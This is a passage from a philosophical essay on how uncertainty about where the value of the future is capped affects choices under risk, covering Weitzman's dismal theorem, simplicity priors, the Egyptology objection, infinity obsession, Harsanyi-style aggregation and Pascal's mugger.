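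Weitzman puts a floor under consumption, so his case does not rest on the infinity. He derives the floor from a parameter λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. Studies of the value of a statistical life suggest that λ is very roughly 100 times consumption for individuals, and Weitzman expects it to be much higher for a whole civilisation. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1% of present consumption if λ = 100 and 0.1% if λ = 1,000. His "dismal theorem" is that, for any number of observations, the price of a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does.

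One of Weitzman's examples involves a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With λ = 1,000 and η = 2, a society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove that risk. The same formulas give 33% if λ = 100 and 98% if λ = 10,000. The result depends heavily on a bound that, he admits, we can at best hope to know to within about an order of magnitude.

The main criticism is that the theorem depends on assumptions about extremes that no evidence supports. A floor on consumption removes the infinity, as does a prior that gives much less credence to very large spreads. Weitzman grants this, and acknowledges in a footnote that the theorem needs a scale-invariant prior. He replies that the finite answer is then very sensitive to the choice of floor or prior. His reply is fair, but an answer that sensitive could still be small, and the theorem alone is no reason to choose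 a large λ over a moderate one.

The parallel with caps is close because λ is itself a cap on what a society can lose. In the example, the society should give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of its consumption, where q is the probability of catastrophe. Weitzman treats λ as a fixed number. If we instead average over possible values of λ, keeping the value of a little extra consumption today the same for each, we can replace λ in the formula with its expected value. A 1% credence in λ = 1,000,000 therefore raises the share to at least 98%, and with a heavy-tailed credence the society should give up almost everything to avoid even a tiny risk.

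But Weitzman's theorem is also about how little a tail thins in response to data. He thinks asteroid strikes are less worrying than climate change partly because astronomers know something about orbits and past collisions. Nobody has any data about caps, so the tail of a person's credence comes entirely from their prior, and no theorem requires that prior to be scale-invariant.

### Favouring short descriptions

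Occam's razor is another way to assign credences without observations. In its most precise form, each whole number c gets credence in proportion to 2^(−K(c)), where K(c) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints c. Because a very short program can print 10^1000, this prior gives it far more credence than a typical number with a hundred digits.

This makes the tail very heavy. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, considers the point beyond which all larger numbers together have a credence below 2^(−n). As n increases, this point moves out faster than any computable function (one that a program can calculate), so the tail shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

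To prove the main step, take any computable function f, such as f(n) = 10^(10^n). A program that prints f(n) + 1 needs only some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes at most about 2 log₂ n bits to specify. The credence in f(n) + 1 is therefore at least some constant divided by n². For large n this is more than 2^(−n), so the point in question must lie beyond f(n).

The expected cap is therefore infinite, and no ordinary heavy tail is much heavier than this prior's. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) contains a general version of the comparison, in which the tail of any convergent series that a program can list is at most a constant multiple of this prior's tail. That covers the doubling example and every power law over whole-number caps with computable credences.

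A harsher penalty for complexity makes no difference, as long as a program can compute it. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proves this for uncertainty about the world. His agent gives every computable hypothesis about its environment at least some computable, positive probability. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, its expected utilities do not converge, because the payoffs under some hypotheses grow faster than the probabilities shrink. The same reasoning works with caps in place of payoffs.

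De Blanc's later paper *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function. This works if the bound is known, but someone who is uncertain about the bound and applies the same kind of prior to it gets an unbounded average.

It is doubtful whether this prior should apply to caps. The results concern the far end of the tail, and the credence in caps just beyond the reachable universe depends on the choice of programming language. Science also has a long record of simple theories that turned out to be right, but there is no such record for the numbers in moral theories. If a cap reflects how many lives it takes to realise everything worthwhile, there is no obvious reason for that number to have a short description.

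The argument also supports the linear view, perhaps more than its user wants. The linear view needs no number, so its description in any ordinary language is shorter than that of a theory with a cap. Someone who assigns credence to moral theories by their simplicity should therefore give the linear view a good deal of credence, and would not be certain that value has a cap.

### Reasons to favour low caps

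The strongest case for a thin tail is that people accept a cap at all because of intuitions about utopias on a human scale. Those intuitions fit a cap of a few star systems or a few thousand, but not one of 10^30. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a different motive for a high cap. If a theory adds up goods and bads separately and has a low cap on the value of goods, a tiny proportion of suffering can spoil an otherwise magnificent future. With a higher cap, it would take more suffering to do so, but Moorhouse and MacAskill still call such views "particularly under-motivated", because they give up the intuition about utopia.

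This should lower a person's credence in high caps, though by less than one might expect. Suppose the person who spreads credence evenly over orders of magnitude from 1 to 10^40 notices that they would refuse to trade a one-star utopia for a 0.1% chance of everything within reach. Suppose they also think this intuition is 100 times as likely if the cap is below 1,000 as if it is higher. Updating on the intuition raises their credence in caps below 1,000 from 7.5% to 89%. But they still have about 5% credence in caps beyond the reachable universe, and their break-even probability only rises from 2.2 × 10^-22 to 1.8 × 10^-21.

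The intuition also can't make a heavy tail thin. The gamble is better whether the cap is a million or 10^60, so the intuition counts equally against both. It therefore lowers the probability of every cap above 1,000 by the same factor, which can't make an infinite expected cap finite. To make it finite, someone who began with an even spread across orders of magnitude would need evidence that favours each order of magnitude over the next by more than ten to one, without end. Intuitions about more extreme gambles might supply some of that evidence. But most people would feel much the same about a 1 in 10^20 chance as about a 1 in 10^40 chance, so their intuitions probably don't distinguish between caps that large.

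Some reasons for accepting a cap also leave room for very high ones. Suppose someone thinks that what matters is variety, and that a life adds value only if it differs from every other life in some important respect. If there are n independent yes-or-no respects that matter, there are 2^n different lives to be lived. With n = 100 that is already about 10^30. If the person is unsure about n, and their credence halves each time n goes up by one, the number of lives has exactly the credences of the doubling example, and its expected value is infinite. (Under the ceiling rule, which suits this view, the average stays bounded.)

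A more direct way to limit credence in high caps is to penalise hypotheses in proportion to their stakes. Some people answer Pascal's mugger this way, giving a probability of only about 1 in 10^n to the hypothesis that someone can affect 10^n lives. We can apply the same penalty to an even spread over orders of magnitude, which has a density proportional to 1/c. Dividing by the stakes makes the density proportional to 1/c². Unlike the even spread, this has a finite total over all caps above 1, and its tail is S(t) = 1/t.

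The penalty therefore solves the problem of spreading credence over an infinite range, but leaves the person exactly on the borderline between bounded and unbounded V. Each tenfold increase in x adds about 2.3 to V, so V has no ceiling. A slightly harsher penalty, such as c^1.1, would give V a ceiling of 11, while a slightly milder one would make V grow as a small power of x.

The penalty is also harder to justify for caps than for muggers. If one person can decide the fate of 10^n others, then few people can be in that position, so it is reasonable to doubt that we are among them. The height of the cap doesn't affect how unusual our own position is. Without such a reason, the person would be treating a moral theory as less likely simply because more would be at stake if it were true. If they really doubt that the first star system is worth as much on theories with high caps, they should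 adjust the exchange rate rather than their credences.

### Whether to rule out the linear view

All of these tails describe the beliefs of someone who is certain that value has a cap. Baker argues that a person who is honest about their uncertainty can't be certain of that. His example of a view without a cap is total welfarism, on which the world gets better in proportion to the welfare it contains. He defends it against dismissal with a point from the philosopher Bradley Monton. However many orphans a decision would help, we can imagine it helping more, and the well-being of the extra orphans matters just as much as that of the others. Baker finds this both coherent and correct, since how much one person's welfare matters doesn't seem to depend on how many other people exist.

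He grants that a consequentialist could instead hold that value rises with total welfare but approaches a ceiling. But the existence of this bounded theory is not a reason to drop the unbounded one from the calculation. He also thinks it seems rationally permissible to value happy days of life linearly and to take risks accordingly, which is a further reason to doubt that rational people must have bounded utility functions.

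An argument that unbounded value contradicts principles of rational choice would justify giving it zero credence only if we were completely certain of the principles and of every step of the argument. That certainty seems hard to justify, since philosophers who have studied these arguments for years disagree about them. Zero credence is also irreversible for anyone who updates in the usual way, because updating multiplies their credence by a number that reflects the new evidence, and zero times any number is zero.

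If someone has any positive credence q in the linear view, the tail never falls below q, so V is unbounded. Further evidence against the linear view can lower q but not reduce it to zero. If the person's other credences follow the power law with a = 1, the capped theories make the reachable universe worth about 52. The linear view contributes more than that if q is above about 5 × 10^-21. Someone who starts with 1% credence in the linear view would need evidence against it of about 2 × 10^18 to one before the capped theories mattered more than the linear view in the choice between one star and all of them.

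### What learning the cap is worth

Someone who is sure that value has a cap but unsure where it is may make the same choices as someone who is certain of a slowly growing value function. The two differ once they can learn more about value before choosing.

Someone with a = 1 has the average V(x) = 1 + ln x for x above 1. They can have one flourishing star system for certain, or a 1% chance of all 10^22 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.01 × 51.7, or about 0.52, and the certain option is worth 1, so they choose the one system.

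Now suppose they can find out where the cap is before they choose. If it is at c, the gamble is worth c/100, up to the limit of what is within reach. They should therefore gamble if the cap is above 100 and take the sure thing otherwise. Their expected value before they find out is the sure 1 plus what they expect to gain from gambling when the cap is high:

1 + 0.01 × ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 100 to t = 10^22

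With S(t) = 1/t, the integral is ln(10^20), or about 46, so the total is about 1.46. Learning the cap is worth almost half a flourishing star system, even though there is a 99% chance that it won't change their choice. They should even accept a 31% risk of ending up with nothing to learn it first. They only need to know whether the cap is above 100.

Someone who is certain that value grows as 1 + ln x also rates the gamble at 0.52 and the star system at 1. But they have nothing to learn about value, so their best option would still be worth 1 if they postponed the choice, and they should not give up any value to postpone it.

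The gain from learning the cap depends on how much credence the person has in high caps. With a = 2, learning the cap raises the expected value only from 1 to 1.0001, because a cap high enough to justify the gamble is so unlikely. With a = 1/2, the gamble is already worth about 2 × 10^9 before they learn anything. Learning that the cap is low would let them avoid a bad gamble, but that adds less than 1 to the expected value.

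MacAskill thinks humanity should first aim for what he calls viatopia, a state in which society can steer itself towards a near-best future without having decided in advance what that future would be. Uncertainty about the cap can be a reason to aim for viatopia first, if reflection would help to locate the cap. The loss from delay is small compared with the value of learning the cap. Ord estimates that waiting ten million years would lose 0.2% of the reachable galaxies. For the person with a = 1, that loss lowers the value of the gamble by about 0.00002, while learning the cap is worth 0.46.

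## Caps on the whole universe and caps on what humanity adds

So far x has started from zero, as if all the good in the universe came from humanity. But a cap might apply to all the good in the universe, including good that existed long before us or lies beyond our reach. Someone who accepts such a cap can be unsure both where it is and how close other good already comes to reaching it. Alternatively, the cap might apply only to the difference humanity makes. These two kinds of cap can imply very different choices, and each faces a serious objection.

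### Adding to a universe that already contains good

Suppose the universe already contains B units of good that humanity can't affect. Adding x star systems raises the total from B to B + x, so a person whose caps apply to the whole universe values the addition at:

V(B + x) − V(B) = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = B to t = B + x

Theories with caps below B drop out of this integral, because on them value levelled off before humanity added anything. Every added star system counts in full on theories with caps above B + x, while some count for less than others on theories with caps in between. The average value of an added star system therefore lies between S(B + x) and S(B), and if these are nearly equal, value is nearly linear in x.

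For the power law with a = 1 and B of at least 1, the integral is ln(1 + x/B).

| Good already in the universe (B) | Value of one more star system | Value of 10^22 more | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 51.7 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 43.7 | 2.3 × 10^-5 |
| 10^10 | 10^-10 | 27.6 | 3.6 × 10^-12 |
| 10^22 | 10^-22 | 0.69 | 1.4 × 10^-22 |
| 10^30 | 10^-30 | 10^-8 | 10^-22 |

With B = 10^30, everything humanity could add is worth a hundred-millionth of what a single star system would be worth in an empty universe. But one star system is then worth only 10^-30, so the break-even probability is within one part in 100 million of the linear figure.

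The heaviness of the tail now hardly matters. For a power law, the slope falls by a factor of (1 + x/B)^a between B and B + x. With B = 10^30 and x = 10^22, the slope falls by about one part in 100 million for a = 1 and two parts in 100 million for a = 2. If there are 10^30 flourishing star systems elsewhere, a person with a = 2 should risk one star system for a 1 in 10^21 chance of all 10^22, whereas in an empty universe they would demand a chance of about 50%.

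Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a cap on the value of the whole universe makes a theory approximately linear in practice. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is tiny compared with the whole, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think vast numbers of alien civilisations very likely exist. Humanity's contribution would then change the total only slightly, and concave functions are approximately linear over small changes.

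The last step holds only if the change is small compared with the distance over which the slope changes, and a change that is small compared with B may not be. Someone who is certain of the curve c(1 − e^(−x/c)) with a ceiling of 1,000 has a break-even probability of about 1 in 1,000 however large B is, because the slope falls by the same proportion over every 1,000 star systems. If they were instead certain of a sharp cap at 1,000, they would be indifferent between all of humanity's possible futures once B reached 1,000.

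Uncertainty about the cap largely repairs the argument. Suppose this person gives a credence of 10^-100 to the same kind of curve with a ceiling of 10^31. At B = 10^30, the low-ceiling curve has about 1,000 × e^(−10^27) of value left to gain, which is negligible even compared with 10^-100. The high-ceiling curve therefore determines every choice, and it is almost exactly linear over 10^22 star systems.

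The argument also fails if B is infinite. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that the universe could be infinite, and an infinite universe might contain infinitely many flourishing star systems. The total would then have reached every finite cap, so humanity would have no reason to add more under any theory with a cap on the whole universe.

### Not knowing how much good there already is

Uncertainty about the cap C and the existing good B matters only through R, the room left beneath the cap, which is C − B if the cap is above B and zero otherwise. Adding x is worth E[min(x, R)] on average, which is the usual formula with R in place of the cap. If B is finite and known, R has an infinite expected value exactly when C does, so existing good doesn't affect whether the average has a ceiling, though it can greatly change the average's shape.

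Doubt about B can restore steeply diminishing returns to what humanity adds. Suppose the person with a = 1 is 99% sure that B = 10^30 but has 1% credence that the rest of the universe contains nothing of value. Weighted by credence, the empty universe contributes about 0.52 to the value of humanity's 10^22 star systems, and the full one contributes about 10^-8. The break-even probability returns to 1.9%, even though the person is 99% sure they live in a universe where it should be 10^-22.

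Even if the credence that the rest of the universe is empty is only one in a trillion, the break-even probability is about 1 in 10,000. It stays within a factor of two of the linear figure only if that credence is at most about 10^-30. So for someone with a = 1, believing that alien civilisations very likely exist isn't enough to keep the break-even probability close to the linear figure. The person who spreads credence evenly over orders of magnitude from 1 to 10^40 doesn't have this problem, because their average is nearly linear in both universes.

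Beckstead and Thomas use a similar case to argue that even when value is capped, unlikely possibilities can determine which option is better. In their Utopia, life is extremely good, and historians have good evidence that it always was, but they can't rule out an unlikely conspiracy theory that a past generation hid a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If a good past has already brought the total close to the cap, the second policy can be better, because a benefit adds much more value if the past was terrible. It is hard to believe that a government should choose policies this way.

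### The ancient Egyptians

Even someone who knows B exactly may find it strange that B matters. Suppose the person with a = 1 can have one flourishing star system for certain or a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10^22. In an otherwise empty universe, the gamble is worth 0.05 and the certain star system 1, so they choose the certain star system. Then astronomers discover that 1,000 star systems flourished in a remote galaxy and died out long ago. The gamble is now worth about 0.04 and the certain star system 0.001, so they should gamble, although they have learned nothing about what either option would bring about.

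Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) calls this kind of complaint the Egyptology Objection. Jefferson McMahan made the earliest version in 1981, though philosophers often credit it to Derek Parfit. It is best known as an argument against judging the world by average well-being. If a new life is good only when it raises the average over everyone who ever lives, then whether to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians fared. Adding up well-being avoids this problem, since the Egyptians contribute the same amount whatever we do, but capping the total brings it back.

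Beckstead and Thomas show how extreme this dependence can be. Their argument is about creating lives, but it applies equally to star systems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a remote galaxy contains 1,000 flourishing star systems, and nobody can affect whether it does. One project would create 10^15 more star systems here if the galaxy does contain them, and nothing otherwise. Another would create 1,000 here with a probability of 1 in 10 trillion, and only if the galaxy is empty. The first project would create a trillion times as many star systems with a trillion times the probability. But if value is capped at 1,000 star systems, the first project is worth nothing, because it succeeds only when the total has already reached the cap. The second project is therefore better.

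Uncertainty about the cap helps here. With a = 1, the first project is worth about 2.8 and the second less than 10^-12. More generally, if the average has no ceiling, some prize is large enough to make the first project better. Uncertainty doesn't remove the milder dependence in the astronomers' case.

One might reply that the Egyptians' happiness lowers the value of everything we could do by the same factor and so changes no choices. For this to hold, V(B + x) − V(B) has to be a fixed multiple of V(x) for each B. Comparing slopes then gives:

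S(B + x) = S(B) × S(x)

Only the exponential tails, S(t) = e^(−rt), and the constant tail of the linear view have this property. So the reply works for someone whose credence falls by the same factor with every extra star system, provided they are also certain of r. If their credences about r follow the gamma distribution from the last section, the tail is (β/(β + t))^k, and existing good has the same effect on their choices as raising β by B. This means that the more good there already is, the more they choose like someone who expects a high cap.

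### Counting only what humanity adds

If the cap applies to the difference humanity makes, the Egyptians and any alien civilisations we can't affect don't count towards it. x is then the amount of good humanity adds to what there would have been without it, and all the earlier results about V(x) still hold. The shape of the tail matters again, and the break-even probability for a = 1 is 1.9%.

The price is a conflict with stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it gives at least as high a probability of an outcome at least that good, and for some level it gives a higher probability. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that anyone who simply wants the world to be better must prefer the dominating option. Their example is a coin toss that affects how good the world will be. Here it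 is with slightly simplified numbers:

| Total good in the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Top up | 20 | 10 |
| Swap | 10 | 21 |

Top up gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and Swap gives an even chance of 10 or 21, so Swap dominates. The only other difference is which side of the coin leads to the better outcome, and that can't affect how good the prospect is.

But Top up adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while Swap adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. If the difference humanity makes is capped at 10, Top up is worth 10 and Swap only 5. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this among the major problems for such caps.

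Uncertainty about the cap can make the conflict smaller or larger. With a = 1, Top up stays ahead until Swap's outcome on tails reaches about 272. For the person who spreads credence evenly from 1 to 10^40, Top up stays ahead only until about 20.1. Uncertainty never removes the conflict entirely, even if the average has no ceiling. If someone has any credence in a finite cap, then for some d, adding 2d is worth less than twice as much as adding d, so we can build the same example with d in place of 10.

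A cap on the difference each agent makes can also lead to a worse outcome overall. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives for certain, while causing some small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. If both gamble, exactly one of them succeeds. With a cap of two lives on the difference each makes, the gamble is worth only one life to each of them, so both choose the safe option. Together they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both had gambled, they would certainly have saved four lives without the harms. A single cap on what humanity adds would prevent this between two people, but two civilisations with separate caps could end up with a worse outcome in the same way, on a much larger scale.

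Measuring the difference humanity makes also requires a baseline. Greaves and colleagues grant a "do nothing" baseline for the sake of argument, but note that it may not be coherent or morally important. For humanity, the natural baseline is a universe in which we go extinct, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that aliens might then settle our part of the cosmos. If those aliens would have built 10^21 flourishing star systems, a human future with 10^21 makes no difference relative to that baseline.

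Greaves and colleagues claim that caring about one's own difference isn't pure benevolence, but not that it is always wrong. A person could still have other reasons, such as wanting a meaningful life, to cap the value they place on the difference they make. But those reasons do little to justify a cap on how good outcomes can be.

### Whether any cap avoids both objections

A cap on the whole universe respects stochastic dominance, because V never falls as the total rises, but it lets facts about the Egyptians affect how options rank. A cap on the difference keeps those facts from mattering but can violate stochastic dominance. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson discusses a result that explains why it is so hard to avoid both problems.

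The strictest way to make the Egyptians irrelevant is to require that adding the same background to two options never changes their ranking, even if the background is correlated with what the options produce. Jeffrey Russell's work implies that no transitive ranking, capped or not, can satisfy both this requirement and stochastic dominance. Wilkinson therefore proposes a weaker requirement, which covers only backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of the options. Combined with stochastic dominance, it implies fanaticism and almost all the other verdicts of expected value theory, so the two together rule out a cap.

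The proof uses a background whose value is extremely uncertain. If the total could fall almost anywhere, a modest sure good barely raises the probability of reaching any given level. A small chance of an enormous good can raise that probability more, at every level. The gamble then dominates the sure good, even for someone who would reject the gamble if they knew the background's value.

Wilkinson illustrates how odd this is with a case about the ancient Indus Valley. Someone could know that years of research into that civilisation would lead them to reject the long shot, whatever they found, and still have to judge the long shot better until they had done the research.

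The proof works only if the background could be bad without limit. If there is a worst possible background, the safe option guarantees a total that exceeds it by the full amount of the sure good, and the long shot doesn't. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an exponential tail if the total is never negative. This exception is narrow, since the universe may well contain more suffering than happiness, and few people have a reason to hold exactly exponential credences about a cap.

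### Being unsure which kind of cap is right

Someone who finds both objections troubling might divide their credence equally between the two kinds of cap. Suppose a = 1 for each and they are certain that B = 10^30. The break-even probability is then 1.9% for caps that apply to the difference and 10^-22 for caps that apply to the universe.

The combined answer again depends on which common unit we choose for the two kinds of theory. If a star system in an otherwise empty universe is worth 1 on both, then all of humanity's star systems together are worth only 10^-8 on theories that cap the value of the whole universe, and the break-even probability is 1.9%. If we instead give the first star system that humanity adds the same value on both, the break-even probability is 2 × 10^-22.

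The argument for the first-star rule supports matching them at the empty universe, since under a universe-wide cap the good elsewhere reduces what another star system adds. But matching them there makes the person cautious only because they have little credence in very high caps. If they instead spread their credence evenly from 1 to 10^40, a star system added to a universe with B = 10^30 is still worth 0.25, and the break-even probability is about 1.8 × 10^-22.

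## What goes wrong when the average has no cap

People usually cap value to avoid giving up a good future for a tiny chance of an enormous one. If they are unsure about the cap and their average is unbounded, they lose that protection, because however small the chance, some finite prize is large enough to justify the gamble. Worse problems appear when a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes, or when one of its prizes is infinite. None of the capped theories in the average has these problems on its own.

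### A gamble worth more than any of its prizes

Suppose V is unbounded, with the first star system worth 1 on every theory. Then for each n = 1, 2, 3, … there is an amount of good xₙ for which V(xₙ) is at least 2^n. A gamble that yields each xₙ with probability 1/2^n has an expected value under V of at least 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

The doubling example assigns credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to caps of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so V(2^m) = m + 1. This gives the following prizes.

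| Probability | Prize in star systems | Value of the prize on V |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 128 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 32,768 | 16 |
| 1/32 | 2 × 10^9 | 32 |
| 1/64 | 9 × 10^18 | 64 |
| 1/128 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 128 |

If a theory caps value at c, the gamble is worth at most c on that theory. It is worth 3 if the cap is 4, and 147 if the cap is 1,024. But these values grow too quickly for their average to be finite. The chance of winning at least 2^k star systems is more than 1/(k + 1), so the gamble is worth more than 2^k/(k + 1) if the cap is 2^k. The credence in that cap is 1/2^k, so it contributes more than 1/(k + 1) to the average. The average is therefore more than 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

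Beckstead and Thomas credit the mathematician Karl Menger with observing in 1934 that any unbounded utility function allows such a gamble. The prizes have to grow much faster here than in the original St Petersburg game, which yields 2^n with probability 1/2^n. That game has infinite value on the linear view but is worth only 3 in the doubling example.

We can work out which gambles cause trouble. Let T(t) be the chance that a gamble yields more than t star systems. The smaller of the prize and the cap exceeds t only if both of them do. If the prize and the cap are independent, this has probability S(t) × T(t), so the gamble's expected value is:

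E[V(X)] = ∫₀^∞ S(t) T(t) dt

If S shrinks like t^(-a) and T like t^(-b), the value is finite exactly when a + b is greater than 1. The original game has b = 1, so its value is finite for any positive a.

A gamble of infinite value leads to strange choices. Suppose the person in the doubling example plays and wins the fifth prize, about 2 billion flourishing star systems. Someone then offers them another play in exchange for the prize. The new play has infinite value on V, so the person should accept, although it has a 15/16 chance of yielding a smaller prize. The swap is an improvement only if the cap is 2^36 or higher, and their credence in that is 1 in 34 billion.

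They would accept the swap whatever they had won. The gamble is therefore better than each of its own possible outcomes. This violates a principle that Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance: if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than the other prospect. Under this principle, the gamble would have to be better than itself, which is impossible. Someone certain of any one cap never violates the principle, because a prospect worth more to them than each outcome of another is also worth more than the average of those outcomes.

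Giving up expected value wouldn't solve the problem. A reckless person can find an x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of it beats some starting amount x₀ for certain, then an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it beats x₁ for certain, and so on. Beckstead and Thomas combine these prizes into one gamble with a 1/2^n chance of each xₙ. The gamble is at least as good as a 1/2^n chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain, so it is better than every one of its outcomes.

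### Any chance of infinite resources

V(x) is finite for any finite number of star systems. But there could be infinitely many flourishing star systems, which would have value c on a theory with its cap at c, and so would have the expected cap, E[C], as their average value across theories. A chance p of infinitely many is worth p × E[C], which is infinite for any positive p if E[C] is infinite.

The person should therefore give up any finite good for any chance of infinite resources, however small. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. No capped theory implies this, because with a cap at c, a chance below 1/c of infinite resources is worth less than one star system. Beckstead and Thomas also show that reckless people are infinity-obsessed even if they don't maximise expected value. For any given sure thing, a reckless person prefers a chance p of some large enough finite prize,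 and the same chance of an infinite prize must be at least as good.

Infinity obsession affects even people whose averages looked harmless within the reachable universe. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a cap at one star system and spreads the remaining 1% over doubling caps. They value all 10^22 reachable stars only 1.73 times as much as one star system, so they would refuse to give up one star system for a 50% chance of all of them. But they should give it up for a 1 in 10^100 chance of infinitely many. That exchange is good only if the cap is above 10^100 star systems, and their credence in that is about 10^-102. If they first found out where the cap was, they would almost certainly refuse.

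We can't compare two options by expected value alone if both offer some chance of infinite resources, since both expected values are infinite. But we can compare the options on each theory and average the differences. Suppose one option gives a chance p of infinite resources and nothing otherwise, while another gives a smaller chance q and x star systems otherwise. If the cap is at c, the first is better by (p − q) × c − (1 − q) × min(x, c). The average of this difference is infinite, because the first term has an infinite average and the second has a finite one. So the person should take the option with the higher chance of infinite resources, however small the difference in chances and however large x is.

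Beckstead and Thomas use a dominance principle to reach the same verdict about reckless people in general. They think that, for all we know about cosmology, infinite payoffs are possible, and that it is hard to claim an action has exactly no effect on their probability. The practical effect may be smaller than it sounds, since a flourishing civilisation would probably be best placed to find infinite resources if there are any. But the reasons for ordinary choices would change. The main reason to avoid smoking might be to improve one's chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, and the risk of lung cancer might be a minor consideration.

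They also imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. These people can use their resources to build an extremely good utopia or to look for an infinite payoff. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they become more certain that it will fail. Someone who adopted a cap to avoid sacrificing a good future for long shots would do the same if their expected cap were infinite.

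### What follows from respecting agreement

One might blame all this on the averaging rule, but Beckstead and Thomas reach a weighted sum of theories without it, from three premises:

- Each theory ranks prospects with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, using its own utility function uᵢ.
- The person also ranks these prospects by expected utility, using some utility function u.
- If A is at least as good as B on every theory the person takes seriously, they don't prefer B. If A is also better on at least one of those theories, they prefer A.

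The third premise is a Pareto assumption. Harsanyi originally applied such an assumption to people, with each uᵢ representing one citizen's preferences and u a social planner's.

His theorem can be proved by listing a prospect's expected utility on each of n theories. If two prospects have the same list, they are equally good on every theory, so the person must be indifferent between them. The person's expected utility for a prospect therefore depends only on its list. The list for a random choice between two prospects is the probability-weighted average of their lists, and the person's expected utility for that choice is the same weighted average of their expected utilities for the two prospects. A function of n numbers that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. The second half of the Pareto assumption lets us choose positive weights.

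One reckless theory makes the sum unbounded whatever its weight, so Beckstead and Thomas don't need to compare units between theories. But they note that the Pareto assumption is most plausible when the person's beliefs about the world don't depend on which theory is true. They also add that more of the good in question must be better on every theory, or there must at least be a limit on how bad it can be. Otherwise one theory could cancel out another.

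The argument doesn't carry over to infinitely many theories, because a function of an infinitely long list can preserve averages without being a weighted sum. Suppose there is one theory for each cap at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The list for a prospect X is then E[min(X, 1)], E[min(X, 2)], E[min(X, 3)], .... Once the cap is above the best possible outcome, every further entry equals E[X]. Someone who ranks prospects by this eventual value makes the same choices as someone certain of the linear view, and never prefers B to A if A is at least as good as B under every cap.

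This rule violates the second half of the Pareto assumption. Five star systems for certain and a coin toss between ten and none both settle at 5, although the certain five are better if the cap is below ten. We can fix this by adding a weighted sum of the capped theories to the rule, with every weight positive. The person then satisfies all three premises, but the slope of their utility function never falls below 1, whereas the slope of any weighted sum of capped theories falls towards zero, as long as the first star system has a finite value. So a person can be certain that value has a cap, respect every point on which their theories agree, and still choose as if they gave some credence to the linear view.

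The premises also allow a person who isn't reckless. Suppose they give some credence to the linear view as well as to every cap, but their utility function is a bounded weighted sum of the capped theories alone, with every weight positive. If A is better than B on the linear view, it is also better on every theory with a cap above every possible outcome of A and B. The linear view therefore never favours one option when all the capped theories are indifferent, so this person satisfies the Pareto assumption and the finite argument doesn't rule them out. But they give the linear view no weight despite having some credence in it, which amounts to setting its exchange rate to zero.

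If all the theories are capped, the premises don't determine whether the person is reckless. That depends on the person's credences and exchange rates. For example, if the caps are 2^k, weights of 1/4^k give a utility function capped at 1, while weights of 1/2^k give one with no cap, and both respect unanimous agreement.

Economists have extended Harsanyi's theorem to infinite sets of people, and the same mathematics applies to theories. Zhou (1997), in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems*, proves that the social utility function is a linear aggregation of the individual ones if and only if it satisfies a Pareto condition. Under some regularity conditions, the aggregation can be written as an integral, the continuous counterpart of a weighted sum. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, also derive a linear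 transformation of the individual rankings for infinite populations, but they state the plain sum only for finite ones. For an infinite sequence of generations, Feng, Ke and McMillan (2022), in *Utilitarianism and social discounting with countably many generations*, add further assumptions to get utilitarian aggregation with unique weights.

### Whether a mugger can exploit doubt about the cap

Users of the forum LessWrong debated the same problem in terms of Pascal's mugger. In *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, the user XiXiDu proposed giving less weight to arguments that depend on vast stakes and tiny probabilities, even if nobody can find the faulty step. One commenter thought fixing the utility function would be easier than fixing the rules of reasoning. If there is a limit to how bad things can be, the expected harm from the mugger's threat is at most that limit times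 a tiny probability.

The reply was that even someone with solid evidence for a bound should leave a small probability that there is no bound, or that it is much higher than they think, so the mugger only has to make a bigger threat. Someone answered in a further comment that the average of the candidate utility functions is itself a utility function, and this average is what has to be bounded. The commenter thought that this was "not difficult to achieve", and that a person whose average diverges never really had a bounded utility function.

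The mugger's strategy works against an unbounded average, though it may take a much bigger offer. In Bostrom's story, Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10^16 chance that the mugger will keep his promise. If Pascal valued happy days as in the doubling example, the mugger would have to offer more than 2^(10^16) of them instead of 10^16. The larger number has about 3 × 10^15 digits, but the mugger can describe it in a few symbols.

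The last commenter is right that the average itself has to be bounded, because it determines what the person chooses. That may not be easy to achieve, since many natural ways of being unsure about the cap make the expected cap infinite. Telling someone that they never had a bounded utility function also doesn't tell them what to change.

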